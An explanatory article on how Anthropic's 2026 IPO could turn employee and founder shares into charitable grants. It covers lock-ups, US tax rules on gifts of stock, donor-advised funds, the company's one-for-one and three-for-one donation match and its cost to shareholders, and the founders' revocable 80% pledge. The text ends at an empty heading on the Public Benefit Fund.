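# Philanthropy from AI-company shares: how employee wealth could reach effective altruism, AI safety and other nonprofits

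## How company shares become charitable grants

Employees of advanced AI companies receive part of their pay as equity, which can be shares, options to buy shares, or rights to future shares. At a few of these companies the equity has become extremely valuable, and many holders have said they will give some of it to charity. The largest of these promises come from Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, which listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a valuation near $1.5 trillion. Contracts, securities rules and tax law govern how a promised share becomes money for malaria nets or researchers' salaries, and at several stages the donation can be delayed for months or fall through.

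### Effective altruism and Anthropic's early staff

Much of the anticipation surrounds charities close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Its followers compare causes by how much a given sum achieves, and they try not to favour people merely because they live nearby. Their money has gone mostly to global health, animal welfare and AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. AI safety nonprofits range from METR, which tests what new AI models can do, to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt their development.

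The effective altruism movement has its own institutions. GiveWell recommends charities based on cost-effectiveness research. Giving What We Can collects public pledges to donate at least 10% of income. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the big grantmaker and has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to the Associated Press.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei is now its chief executive. They worried that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Effective altruists had been funding work on AI safety since before either company existed, so a new laboratory that put safety first was likely to recruit among them.

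Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* lists several personal ties between Anthropic and effective altruism. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote a blog post in 2019 on why he identified as an effective altruist. Co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark and the researcher Amanda Askell have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, recalls that he and Dario Amodei spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing what kinds of charity could do the most good.

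It is harder to judge how common these ties are in today's workforce. The Amodeis have since distanced themselves from the movement. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco early in 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, cites a Financial Times count of more than 60 current and former employees who have taken the 10% pledge. That number equals roughly 1% of Anthropic's staff of about 5,300. Many people give without taking a pledge, and the early employees, among whom the movement was strongest, probably hold far more stock each than last year's recruits. Even so, Transformer's view that EA will "inevitably" have an outsized influence on where the money goes seems more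 likely to hold for the first hundred employees than for the latest thousand.

### Vesting and the first chances to sell

When the company hires someone, it grants her equity, usually as options, which let her buy shares at a fixed price, or as stock units, which are promises of shares later. She cannot sell or donate any of it yet. The equity becomes hers as it vests, commonly over four years at technology companies, with nothing vesting in the first twelve months. If she leaves early, she forfeits whatever has not vested and cannot donate it.

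Even after they vest, shares in a private company are hard to sell because there is no open market for them and the company usually has to approve any transfer. Companies sometimes arrange tender offers, in which holders may sell a limited number of shares at a set price.

Anthropic has given employees at least two opportunities to sell shares. In 2025 it offered to buy back shares from current and former staff with two years' service, as The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported at the time. Each person could sell up to 20% of their holding, to a maximum of $2 million, at a company valuation of $61.5 billion. Because of the maximum, anyone with more than $10 million in shares could sell less than 20%. In February 2026, after a funding round that valued the company at $380 billion, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6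 billion of shares. Transformer described this as their first opportunity to sell, although the 2025 offer came earlier.

The difference between the two sales affects how much later donors can give. Anthropic's valuation at its listing was about 24 times the 2025 figure, though the share price rose by less because the company kept issuing new shares. Employees who sold in 2025 to donate could have given far more by waiting, but waiting carried the risk that the shares would not rise. Most seem to have preferred to hold, and early in 2026 buyers were reportedly struggling to find employees willing to sell.

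### The listing and the lock-up

An initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange, creates the open market that private shares lack, but does not by itself give employees much cash. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each, and the banks managing the sale then took up an option on another 147 million. Of the $93.5 billion raised, about $91.6 billion went to the company and the remaining $2 billion or so went to the seven founders, who sold some 23.6 million shares in total (Anthropic, 2026).

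Published valuations of Anthropic conflict, mainly because they count different shares. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* gives two values based on the first day's closing price of $97.17. The company was worth $1.3 trillion counting only the shares then outstanding, and $1.8 trillion "fully diluted", which adds the shares that options, stock units and similar rights will create later. The familiar $1.5 trillion figure is the fully diluted value at the offer price. On 24 November, when the stock was just under $83, newspapers could report the company's value as either $1.5 trillion or little more than $1 trillion, depending on which shares they counted.

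Anthropic's share price has moved sharply. It fell below the $83 IPO price on 24 November amid a wider sell-off in technology stocks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, and touched $73.85 the next day. The shares then rose for six sessions to a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. They closed that day at $121.04, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*, which cites CNBC. A planned gift of 10,000 shares would have risen in value from about $740,000 to $1.2 million in little more than a week.

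Most employees could do nothing about it either way, because they are under a lock-up, a period after an IPO in which employees and other early holders may not sell or transfer most of their shares. The lock-up is meant to keep heavy insider selling from driving down the price. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* took these from the prospectus before the company enlarged the offering. The table groups the stages, with calendar dates counted from 18 November 2026, when the registration took effect.

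| Stage | Most shares that can come free |
|---|---|
| First trading day to 2 February 2027, in five steps | 1.6 billion |
| After the annual results for 2026, in six steps | 4.1 billion |
| After the first-quarter results for 2027 (first step no later than 17 May), in five steps | 4.8 billion |
| After the second-quarter results, in six steps | 3.1 billion |
| After the third-quarter results, or on 18 November 2027 if that comes sooner | 1.9 billion |

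These figures are upper limits on sales by all holders, including outside investors, and not forecasts. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the IPO and may sell another 35% after the first results, early in 2027. The rest stay locked for longer, which is consistent with the Associated Press report that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring. The founders must wait longest. Apart from what they sold in the offering, they may transfer up to 29% of their locked shares from about May 2027 and the remainder only towards the end of that year.

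The first-day figures also allow a rough estimate of the whole pool. Up to 316 million shares held by directors, officers, and current and former staff, excluding founders, could be sold on the first trading day. If those shares were the 10% that employees could sell, the group holds roughly 3.2 billion shares, worth about $260 billion at the offer price. The estimate is loose because it is unclear whether the count includes unvested shares.

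Even after the lock-up, Anthropic employees cannot sell whenever they like. Once the two early windows have passed, most staff must use a 10b5-1 plan, a written instruction that fixes in advance how many shares to sell, at what price and when. Employees can set up a plan only in a five-day window around quarterly results, and many must then wait 60 days, twice the US minimum for ordinary employees. Someone subject to that wait who adopts a plan in mid-May 2027 would make her first sale in mid-July. Companies generally impose such requirements on senior executives, while other staff face ordinary blackout periods. Mint's account concerns sales, but corporate trading policies often restrict gifts of stock as well, because a donor with inside knowledge could time a gift for when the price is high and so claim a larger deduction.

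The employee then has to decide to give, and this is the step where the most money could be lost. A pledge to give may or may not be binding. The founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth is voluntary and revocable, according to Dagens PS. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than their predecessors.

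### Why donors give shares rather than cash

A donor whose shares are free to move can sell them and give the proceeds, or give the shares themselves. US tax law strongly favours giving the shares if they have risen a great deal in value. Under section 170 of the Internal Revenue Code, someone who has held shares for more than a year and gives them to a public charity can deduct their full market value from her taxable income. Nobody pays tax on the gain, because the donor never sold the shares and the charity, which is exempt from income tax, can sell them immediately and keep all the proceeds.

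A Californian in the top tax bracket, with $5 million of other income in 2026, might own $1 million of shares that she acquired years ago for almost nothing. If she sold them, she would owe 37.1% of the gain in tax, made up of 20% in federal capital gains tax, a 3.8% federal tax on investment income and 13.3% in California, which taxes gains like wages.

| | Sells, then gives the cash | Gives the shares |
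|---|---|---|
| Tax on the gain | $371,000 | $0 |
| Charity receives | $629,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Federal tax saved by the deduction, at 35% | $220,000 | $350,000 |
| California tax saved by the deduction, at 13.3% | $84,000 | $133,000 |
| Total tax saved by the deduction | $304,000 | $483,000 |

Giving the shares directly provides the charity with 59% more than selling them first and giving the cash, and it also leaves the donor better off. If she sold the shares and kept the money, she would have $629,000. If she gives them away, she forgoes that sum but saves $483,000 in tax on her other income, so a $1 million gift leaves her $146,000 worse off. Selling first and giving the cash would leave her $325,000 worse off.

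The table uses 35% because, from 2026, the tax law that Congress passed in July 2025 caps the value of itemised deductions at 35 cents in the dollar for people who pay the top rate of 37%. The law also disallows deductions for the first part of each year's giving, up to 0.5% of income. This floor would reduce the donor's tax savings by $8,750 if she gave the shares and by $10,500 if she sold them first, because the sale would raise her income. California's restriction on high earners' deductions would reduce the state savings in both columns. None of this changes the ranking, but the floor gives donors some reason to make one large gift instead of several yearly ones.

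The annual income limit is a bigger constraint. A donor can deduct gifts of appreciated shares to public charities only up to 30% of her adjusted gross income each year, compared with 60% for cash. She can carry any excess forward for five more years. An engineer with an income of $500,000 could therefore deduct $150,000 a year, or $900,000 over six years. If she gave $10 million of stock at once, she would avoid capital gains tax on all of it but lose most of the deduction. If she also sold $10 million of shares for herself that year, and they had cost her little, her income would rise to about $10.5 million and her limit to over $3 million. The tax rules encourage donors to make large gifts in the same years as large sales, which for Anthropic's staff means 2027 and the years just after.

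The donor also has to give the shares before she has in effect committed to selling them. If she gives them to a charity when a tender offer for them is almost complete, courts can treat the gain as hers, and she would then owe tax on it.

A rich donor who sets up her own private foundation, a charity that one person or family usually funds and controls, gets less generous tax treatment. The deduction limit for appreciated shares falls to 20% of income. More importantly, she can deduct shares in a private company only at what she paid for them, which for a founder is close to nothing. Listed shares are deductible at market value, within a limit on how much of any one company a family may give this way. Anthropic's listing therefore opened a route that had made little tax sense before. Even after a listing, a lock-up, which restricts trading, can keep shares from counting as publicly traded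 for tax purposes. The donor then needs a formal appraisal, and the appraiser may well value the shares below the market price.

Stock units are taxed differently. When they turn into shares, the law treats the shares' value that day as wages. At top rates, federal and Californian taxes take more than half of that value, and employers normally withhold some of the shares to cover the bill. The remaining shares have a cost basis equal to that day's price, so giving them away immediately avoids no capital gains tax and is much like giving cash from salary. Giving shares has a tax advantage over giving cash only if the employee has held them for over a year and they have risen in value, and the advantage applies only to the rise. The million-dollar example therefore fits founders, and early staff who exercised cheap options long ago, better than it fits a recent recruit.

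### From the gift to the grant

Few donors give shares directly to the charity they want to support. A small nonprofit may have no brokerage account, and the donor may need the deduction this year before she has decided whom to fund. Donors usually use a donor-advised fund (DAF) instead, which is an account at a public charity called the sponsor. The donor gives shares to the sponsor irrevocably and takes the deduction at once. The sponsor generally sells the shares and invests the proceeds, and the donor later recommends grants. Because the sponsor counts as a public charity, she gets the 30% limit and a deduction at market value even for shares that are not yet listed, which explains much of the appeal of DAFs to employees of private companies. Anthropic has arrangements with several providers, including Daffy, and matches employees' gifts of equity with its Class N stock. According to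 Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares carry no votes but otherwise have the same rights as Class A shares, and they generally convert to Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. A charity that receives Class N shares can therefore sell them to the public, as other shareholders can.

From this point the donor cannot take the money back, even if the share price changes or she changes her mind. But federal law sets no deadline for an individual DAF to pay anything out, so a gift that counts as charity on her tax return may not reach a working nonprofit for years. Adam Nash, chief executive of Daffy, a business that hosts such accounts, expects AI employees to give quickly. "They are giving now, right?" he told the Associated Press. At the time, most of the shares in question could not yet be transferred.

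When the donor recommends a grant, the sponsor checks that the recipient qualifies and has the final say. The sponsor may not fund an individual or a political campaign, which matters somewhat to donors whose main interest is AI policy. The recipient also has to have a use for the money. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, said deploying philanthropic capital is "hard" and "not an automatic step". A charity that ran on $2 million last year cannot hire well enough to spend $20 million this year, so a careful donor may hold back any money it cannot yet use.

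## Anthropic's plan to match employees' share donations

Anthropic adds its own shares to those its employees donate, an incentive that few employees elsewhere have. For early staff, it adds three shares for each one they give. By 30 September 2026, it had reserved more than 550 million shares to match employees' pledged gifts, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays reporting by the technology site TechCrunch. At the offer price of $83, the reserve was worth about $46 billion, more than twice the likely value of the pledges.

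### The terms

In 2022 Anthropic's job advertisements listed a three-for-one match on donations of up to half of a recruit's equity grant. By early 2025 its careers page listed a one-for-one match on up to a quarter of the grant. People who joined on the older terms appear to have kept them.

The plan Anthropic filed with its prospectus sets a one-for-one match for staff whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024, according to a passage quoted by Protos, a finance and cryptocurrency news site. Some accounts instead date the change to the start of 2025, probably because outsiders noticed the new wording on the careers page around then, but the plan itself is better evidence. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) also cites the filed documents but distinguishes only between longer-serving and newer employees. Because the match depends on the date of the offer letter, someone who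 received an offer in April 2024 and started work that autumn should still get three for one.

The seven founders reportedly do not qualify, and the number of shares Anthropic has reserved for the match supports this. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, so together they hold about 1.7 billion shares. A three-for-one match on half of those shares would take about 2.5 billion new shares, more than four times what Anthropic has reserved.

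The cap changed as well as the ratio, so the two sets of terms differ by more than the ratios alone. The table compares two employees who each received 100,000 shares and give as much as the company will match.

| | Offer letter before 17 May 2024 | Offer letter on or after that date |
|---|---|---|
| Employee gives | 50,000 shares | 25,000 shares |
| Anthropic adds | 150,000 shares | 25,000 shares |
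| Charity receives | 200,000 shares | 50,000 shares |
| Value to charity at $83 | $16.6 million | $4.15 million |
| Employee keeps | 50,000 shares | 75,000 shares |

The early employee's charities receive twice as many shares as the company granted her. If she also gets the full tax advantage of giving long-held shares, as in the earlier Californian example, charities can receive about $27 for each dollar she gives up.

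Anthropic promises a number of shares rather than a sum of money, so the value of the match changes with the share price. The 550 million reserved shares were worth about $41 billion at the low of 25 November and $67 billion at the close on 3 December.

### Who is bound, and when

Employees who pledge shares do not donate them right away. Much of the pledged stock is still subject to the lock-up, and some of it may have to vest first. The total donated will depend on whether employees keep their pledges, as UA.News notes, and on the share price when they donate.

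Probably no one could force employees to honor their pledges. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to give, particularly when a named charity has spent money because it expected the gift. But if an employee has promised shares to charities she will choose later, no charity is in a good position to sue. Anthropic might be able to hold her to a signed pledge, but it has little financial reason to try, since each pledged share she keeps saves the company the one or three shares it would have given to match it.

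Anthropic's commitment becomes much firmer once an employee has donated. Under the plan's wording, as quoted by Protos, the company "will donate one non-voting share" for each share or equivalent that a later hire donates. Protos' own summary uses "may" instead of "will", but the plan's wording is the better guide.

Anthropic's accounts fit the same reading. Under American accounting rules, a company records an unconditional promise to charity as an expense when it makes the promise, and a promise that depends on a later event when that event happens. If Anthropic had treated every pledge as a debt to charity, it would have recorded all the reserved shares, worth roughly $39 billion at its board's September valuation. For the third quarter of 2026 it recorded $2 billion, for gifts employees had already made.

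Reserving the shares shows that Anthropic expects to need them, but nobody owns them yet. Companies often keep the right to amend such plans, and Anthropic might be able to change the match on gifts that employees have not yet made. Its record is reassuring, because when it cut the terms in 2024 it kept the three-for-one match for earlier recruits. A charity budgeting for 2028 should still not count the pledge or the match as income until the employee has transferred the shares.

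### How much employees have pledged

The size of the reserve implies roughly how many shares employees have pledged. About 84% of it, or 462 million shares, is for staff on three-for-one terms. The company matches each share they pledge with three, so they must have pledged about 154 million. The other 88 million reserved shares are for staff on one-for-one terms, who must have pledged the same number. Employees have therefore pledged about 242 million shares in total.

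| | Shares pledged | Company match | Pledges at $83 | Match at $83 | Pledges at $95 | Match at $95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three for one | 154 million | 462 million | $12.8bn | $38.3bn | $14.6bn | $43.9bn |
| One for one | 88 million | 88 million | $7.3bn | $7.3bn | $8.4bn | $8.4bn |
| Total | 242 million | 550 million | $20.1bn | $45.7bn | $23.0bn | $52.3bn |

Canelakes reports that TechCrunch estimated $23 billion in pledges and $53 billion in matching shares at $95 a share, roughly where the stock traded early on its first day. Both sums are part of TechCrunch's $156 billion estimate for all of Anthropic's charitable commitments except the founders' pledge. TechCrunch probably started from the same reserve as the table, so its agreement with the table confirms the arithmetic but is not independent evidence about the pledges.

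The estimate could be too low or too high. Anthropic reserved "more than" 550 million shares, and the count excludes pledges made after 30 September. But the figure may include the shares that the company handed over in October for gifts already made, and it probably includes pledges of unvested equity, some of which employees will forfeit.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the programme, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), a syndicated agency report. With a staff of 5,300, that is about 2,650 people, and the average pledge would be about 91,000 shares, worth $7.6 million at the offer price. The actual pledges must be much less even, because nearly two-thirds of the pledged shares come from people with offer letters from before mid-May 2024, when the company was much smaller. Some of those people may since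 have left.

A participation rate of one half is high, given that only about 60 current and former employees are known to have taken the 10% pledge associated with effective altruism. Many participants must have no declared tie to the movement. The rate doesn't measure how much each participant pledged, though. Judging by the first-day lock-up figures, current and former staff hold very roughly 3.2 billion shares, and the 242 million pledged are less than 8% of that. If half of the staff had pledged up to their caps, and held an average amount of stock, the figure would be between 12% and 25%. Either most participants have pledged well below the cap, or the people with the largest holdings have been less inclined to take part. Earlier donations, which no longer count as pledges, may explain some of the gap.

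Anthropic has said that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good". On this reconstruction, employees' pledges and the match account for four to five percentage points of that. Most of the rest comes from the founders and the company's own fund.

### What has already moved

Anthropic has already given away some of the matching shares, recording a charitable expense of $540 million for 2025, which it paid in stock. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives operating expenses of $12.65 billion for the year, so the charitable expense was about 4% of that total. It was also about 12% of revenue, which was nearly $4.6 billion.

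The number of shares behind the $540 million is less certain, but it can be roughly estimated from the prices investors paid. Protos calculates that, adjusted for a later share split, investors paid $5.61 a share in March 2025 and $14.10 in September. If the whole expense was for matching, and Anthropic valued its shares between those prices, it gave charities between 38 million and 96 million shares. Any shares that a charity account kept until the listing would have multiplied in value, without Anthropic recording any further expense.

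Employees donated shares in August 2026. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense for the match in the third quarter and delivered about 28 million Class N shares in October. Protos divided the expense by the number of shares to get $71.43 a share, the first public clue to how the board valued the company that autumn. Both numbers are rounded, so the true figure could be between about $69.50 and $73.35. The board had also applied a discount because the shares were not yet trading on an exchange. Anthropic can use the market price from now on.

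Employees' own gifts that August must have been smaller than the match. If everyone who gave had a three-for-one match, they gave 9.3 million shares, worth about $670 million. If everyone had a one-for-one match, they gave 28 million, worth the full $2 billion. If the mix of staff was the same as in the reserve, they gave about 12 million, worth just under $900 million. That is a large sum for employees to give away in a month, three months before the listing, and it is the best evidence so far that many of them mean to keep their pledges, although it is only about 5% of what they appear to have promised.

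### The cost to shareholders

Anthropic pays for the match by issuing new shares instead of spending cash. This dilutes the existing shares, meaning each represents a slightly smaller part of the company. If Anthropic issues all 550 million reserved shares, they will make up about 3% of the company, counting every share that options and stock units will eventually create. An investor with $10,000 in the stock would then bear roughly $300 of the cost. Founders and employees also share the cost in proportion to their holdings, including employees who donate nothing.

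The match affects voting power less, because Class N shares carry no votes until a charity sells them. The founders jointly control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and new shares do not reduce that percentage.

Before the listing, Weinberg wrote in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the matching expense in the company's figures for prospective investors gave a glimpse of the wealth about to reach nonprofits and its cost to shareholders. Investors who look mainly at adjusted profit could easily miss the expense, because Anthropic excludes it from that measure.

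Companies commonly leave out expenses paid in shares. They argue that these expenses use no cash and are a poor guide to whether the business makes money from its customers. The expense of the match is also erratic, because it depends on when employees give and on the share price at the time. A quarter with a donation window would look much worse than the one before it, even if sales were just as good.

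Whether Anthropic appeared profitable in the third quarter of 2026 depended on the measure used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, gives revenue of $16.8 billion and, citing Bloomberg, an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies an adjusted profit of about $1.8 billion. That figure leaves out the $2 billion match and other items. Subtracting the match alone would turn the profit into a small loss.

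The match could affect Anthropic's results far more in later quarters. Most staff will be free to give during 2027. If they delivered 25% of the pledged shares within three months, the match would cost Anthropic about $11 billion at the offer price, six times its adjusted profit for the third quarter of 2026.

That the match uses no cash is a weak reason to leave it out when calculating Anthropic's earnings. To undo the dilution from the August gifts, Anthropic would have to buy back 28 million shares, which would take $2 billion in cash at the board's valuation. It could have matched employees' gifts in dollars, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the listing. But it also had around $800 billion of commitments to pay for computing, which is a good reason to give shares and keep the cash. Giving shares still costs shareholders something, and investors should subtract it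 when working out what Anthropic earns for them.

A shareholder might also dislike having no say over where the money goes, since employees choose the causes and a match ordinarily goes to the same recipient as the original gift. TechCrunch's interviews, as summarised by UA.News, suggest that much of the money will reach groups linked to effective altruism and AI safety. Some of those groups want rules that would slow Anthropic down or raise its costs. A pension fund that holds the stock could therefore end up paying a small part of the cost of a campaign against its own investment, and it could not vote to end the plan while the founders hold a majority.

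Anthropic can answer much of this complaint. Anyone who bought shares in the offering could read about the match first, and a buyer who expects 3% dilution can pay 3% less. Earlier investors have a stronger complaint, because they bought when the shares were worth a fraction of today's price and few people could have guessed how large the match would become. But Anthropic had been advertising a three-for-one match to job applicants since at least 2022, and those investors have also done extremely well. Shares bought at $5.61 in March 2025 were worth nearly 15 times as much at the offer price.

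Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. That duty does not require it to match donations, but it makes it harder for a shareholder to argue that the directors must consider only returns. In Associated Press' *Anthropic announces ‘Claude Corps’ to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively* (2026), Daniela Amodei said the company would be open about decisions that seem to conflict with its commercial interests, and that people who dislike its values "don't work with us". She was speaking about the company in general, not the match, but the same reply would apply to shareholders who object to the match.

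### Pay, promises and the cut of 2024

The match is also a form of pay, and it looks less extravagant beside Anthropic's ordinary stock grants. After June 2026, Anthropic's board approved grants of about 91 million stock units to staff, worth $5.8 billion at the time, according to Protos. That is more than three times the 28 million shares that went to charity through the August match.

Anthropic's early terms were hard for a competitor to beat when recruiting someone who already wanted to give. Suppose that in 2022 a researcher planned to donate half of her equity. If Anthropic granted her 100,000 shares, she could keep 50,000 and charity would receive 200,000, including the match. A rival with equally valuable stock and no match would have had to offer her 250,000 shares for the same result. Under the later terms, a rival would need only 125,000 shares to equal a 100,000-share Anthropic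 grant for a recruit who gives a quarter of it.

The match should have made Anthropic relatively more attractive to people who wanted to donate, without raising the pay of everyone else. The company's leaders have reason to want to select for such people. Fore (2026), writing in Fortune before the listing, reported that Dario Amodei was worried about AI workers putting money before mission, and that interviewers had begun asking candidates about the subject. Giving away half of one's shares is harder to fake than an answer to an interview question, although an applicant could still take the job and never make the gift.

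The plan may also help employees keep promises they made when their shares were hard to sell. Pledging half of an uncertain fortune is easier than giving it away once the shares can be sold. If an early employee backs out of a pledge of 50,000 shares, charities lose 200,000 once the company's match is counted, which should weigh on someone who pledged sincerely. But the pressure is only moral, because she keeps her shares if she changes her mind. Its strength will become clear only when the lock-up ends.

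The most generous terms may also have changed behaviour least. Early staff, who received them, included many committed effective altruists who would probably have given a good deal without any match, so the plan mostly adds shareholders' money to their gifts. Charities still benefit from that money, but if Anthropic wanted to persuade people who would not otherwise have given, the later, less generous match may have achieved more per share.

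Anthropic does not appear to have explained publicly why it cut the terms, but cost is the most likely reason. At the old three-for-one ratio, the later group's 88 million pledged shares would need a match of 264 million shares instead of 88 million. The extra 176 million shares would be worth $14.6 billion at the offer price, and the total would be higher if employees had used the old, higher cap to pledge more. The company was also going to hire thousands more people, and it could have owed charity three shares for every two it granted to staff under the old terms, compared with at most one for every four under the new terms.

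## The Anthropic founders' pledge and the company's Public Benefit Fund

News reports often add two other promises of Anthropic stock to the employee programme, each worth more than the employees' pledges and the match combined. The seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the offer price, but they can change their minds. The company has also committed 5% of its stock, about $70 billion, to its Public Benefit Fund, which it owns. Neither promise has a timetable.

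### Why the founders made the pledge

Dario Amodei set out the pledge in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of AI that he published on 26 January 2026. The pledge covers him, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah.

Amodei's main reason was inequality. *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) quotes his fear of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". He pointed out that, even before most of AI's economic effects had arrived, Elon Musk's fortune, then nearly $700 billion, exceeded John D. Rockefeller's at the height of the Gilded Age. He argued that wealthy people have an obligation to help solve the problem, and regretted that many of them, especially in technology, now dismiss philanthropy as "inevitably fraudulent or useless".

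Giving to charity addresses only part of that worry. It shrinks the founders' fortunes, but outside investors keep theirs, and the founders still choose who benefits. Amodei did not claim that philanthropy would be enough. He presented his near-term proposals as ways to get through a transition, and he hopes AI can help redesign markets afterward.

The pledge is worth far more now than when he wrote. The first row of the table is based on 80% of the $3.7 billion that Forbes then estimated for each founder. The other rows are based on 80% of the roughly 1.69 billion shares that the founders held before the listing, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

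| Date and price | Value of the pledge |
|---|---|
| January 2026, Forbes estimates | $21 billion |
| October 2026, latest private price (about $59 a share) | $79 billion |
| 18 November, offer price of $83 | $112 billion |
| 25 November, low of $73.85 | $100 billion |
| 3 December, close of $121.04 | $164 billion |

At the offer price, a founder who gave away 80% would still have about $4 billion, more than Forbes's January estimate of each founder's total wealth.

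### What the founders can still decide

According to Canelakes, Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that do not legally bind the founders. Each founder has made a separate promise, worth $16 billion on average at the offer price, so one could withdraw without releasing the others. The founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients.

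The word "revocable" is weak evidence that anyone plans to back out, because American tax law gives rich donors a good reason to avoid binding pledges. If a founder legally owed a gift to a university, her private foundation could not legally pay it, because the tax authorities would treat the payment as settling her personal debt. Anthropic's lawyers would also want to warn investors that the founders may do something else with their shares.

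The choice of recipient could matter more. Sataua lists charities, private foundations and donor-advised funds as possible recipients. A founder could move $16 billion of stock into a foundation that she controls and fairly claim to have kept her promise, although the foundation would have to spend only about 5% of its assets a year. If all seven founders did this, their foundations would have to spend about $5.6 billion a year out of $112 billion, valuing the stock at the offer price. That would still be a very large amount of grants.

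The founders have sold very little so far. The 23.6 million shares they sold in the offering were about 1.4% of their combined holdings. Under the pledge, they may keep or sell 20% of those holdings, or some 338 million shares, so the sale used 7% of that allowance and none of the shares promised to charity.

The lock-up prevents the founders from giving most of the rest soon. From about May 2027 they may transfer 29% of their locked shares, or roughly 480 million. If they gave away all of those at once, they would have fulfilled a little over a third of the pledge. They could give the remainder from late 2027, but recipients could not easily sell it all. The pledge covers 1.35 billion shares, more than the 1.13 billion that investors bought in the whole IPO, so a careful charity would sell over several years to avoid pushing down the price.

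Anthropic's founders can give away most of their stock without losing voting control, a concern that sometimes leads founders of other companies to keep theirs. Their 50.1% of the votes on general matters comes from a special share owned by a company called Founder LLC. Sataua reports that a founder can remain a member of Founder LLC by keeping 2% of the ordinary shares she held at the IPO. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* adds that each continuing member has one vote on how to use the special share. If all seven founders kept only the minimum, they would own about 0.2% of the company and still control a majority of the votes on general matters.

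This makes the pledge easier to keep, but it also means the founders would give away much of their wealth without losing any voting control. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, limits what they can do with their votes because it elects most of the board.

Tax savings are unlikely to be the main motive. If a founder sold the $4 billion of shares she may keep and gave the other $16 billion to public charities in the same year, she could deduct only about $1.2 billion that year, because deductions for appreciated shares are limited to 30% of income. She would need billions in further income over the next five years to use the rest. She would avoid capital gains tax on the donated shares, but she would also owe none if she kept them.

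### Whether billionaires keep such promises

The closest precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010. Signatories promise to give most of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. The promise is not legally binding either. Fore notes that critics complain that most signatories have yet to follow through, and recounts reports that the investor Peter Thiel encouraged Musk to abandon the pledge because Gates would give the money "to left-wing nonprofits".

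In 2025, the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning research group, compared signatories' estimated wealth with their known gifts. Of the 57 American individuals and couples who had signed in the first year, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 166% after inflation. Only one living couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given away enough to meet the pledge. Of the 22 American signatories who had died, eight had met it.

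Living pledgers can still keep the promise by leaving the money in their wills, so the result for them is less damning than it sounds. It does show how easily a fortune can grow faster than its owner gives it away, because someone whose wealth grows by 10% a year has to give away more than that to shrink it. The result for pledgers who have died is a better test, and eight out of 22 is poor. But the group is small, and the public cannot see everything in a private estate.

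Outsiders can more easily check the pledge by Anthropic's founders. The founders pledged a percentage of their shares, so a rise in the share price does not change the number of shares they promised to give. Directors and senior officers of a listed American company must also report gifts of its stock to the Securities and Exchange Commission within two business days, a rule that covers at least Dario and Daniela Amodei. By 2029 it should be clear how many shares those two have given away, although the reports may not show which charities finally received the money.

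Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have signed Giving What We Can's 10% pledge, but it is a weaker guide to what will happen to their shares, because it applies to each year's income and unsold stock produces none. A founder could keep the pledge in full without ever donating a share. Members also record their own donations, so a gap in the records may mean that someone stopped giving or only that they stopped logging gifts.

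Amodei's past giving is somewhat encouraging. In 2010, as a doctoral student, he wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog about how he had chosen his 2009 donation. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) mentions the post because a critic had found it. Someone who thought hard about small gifts as a student seems less likely than most billionaires to forget about a large one. The same inference can't be made for all seven founders, and even a sincere donor can take decades to give away $16 billion.

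### The terms of the Public Benefit Fund

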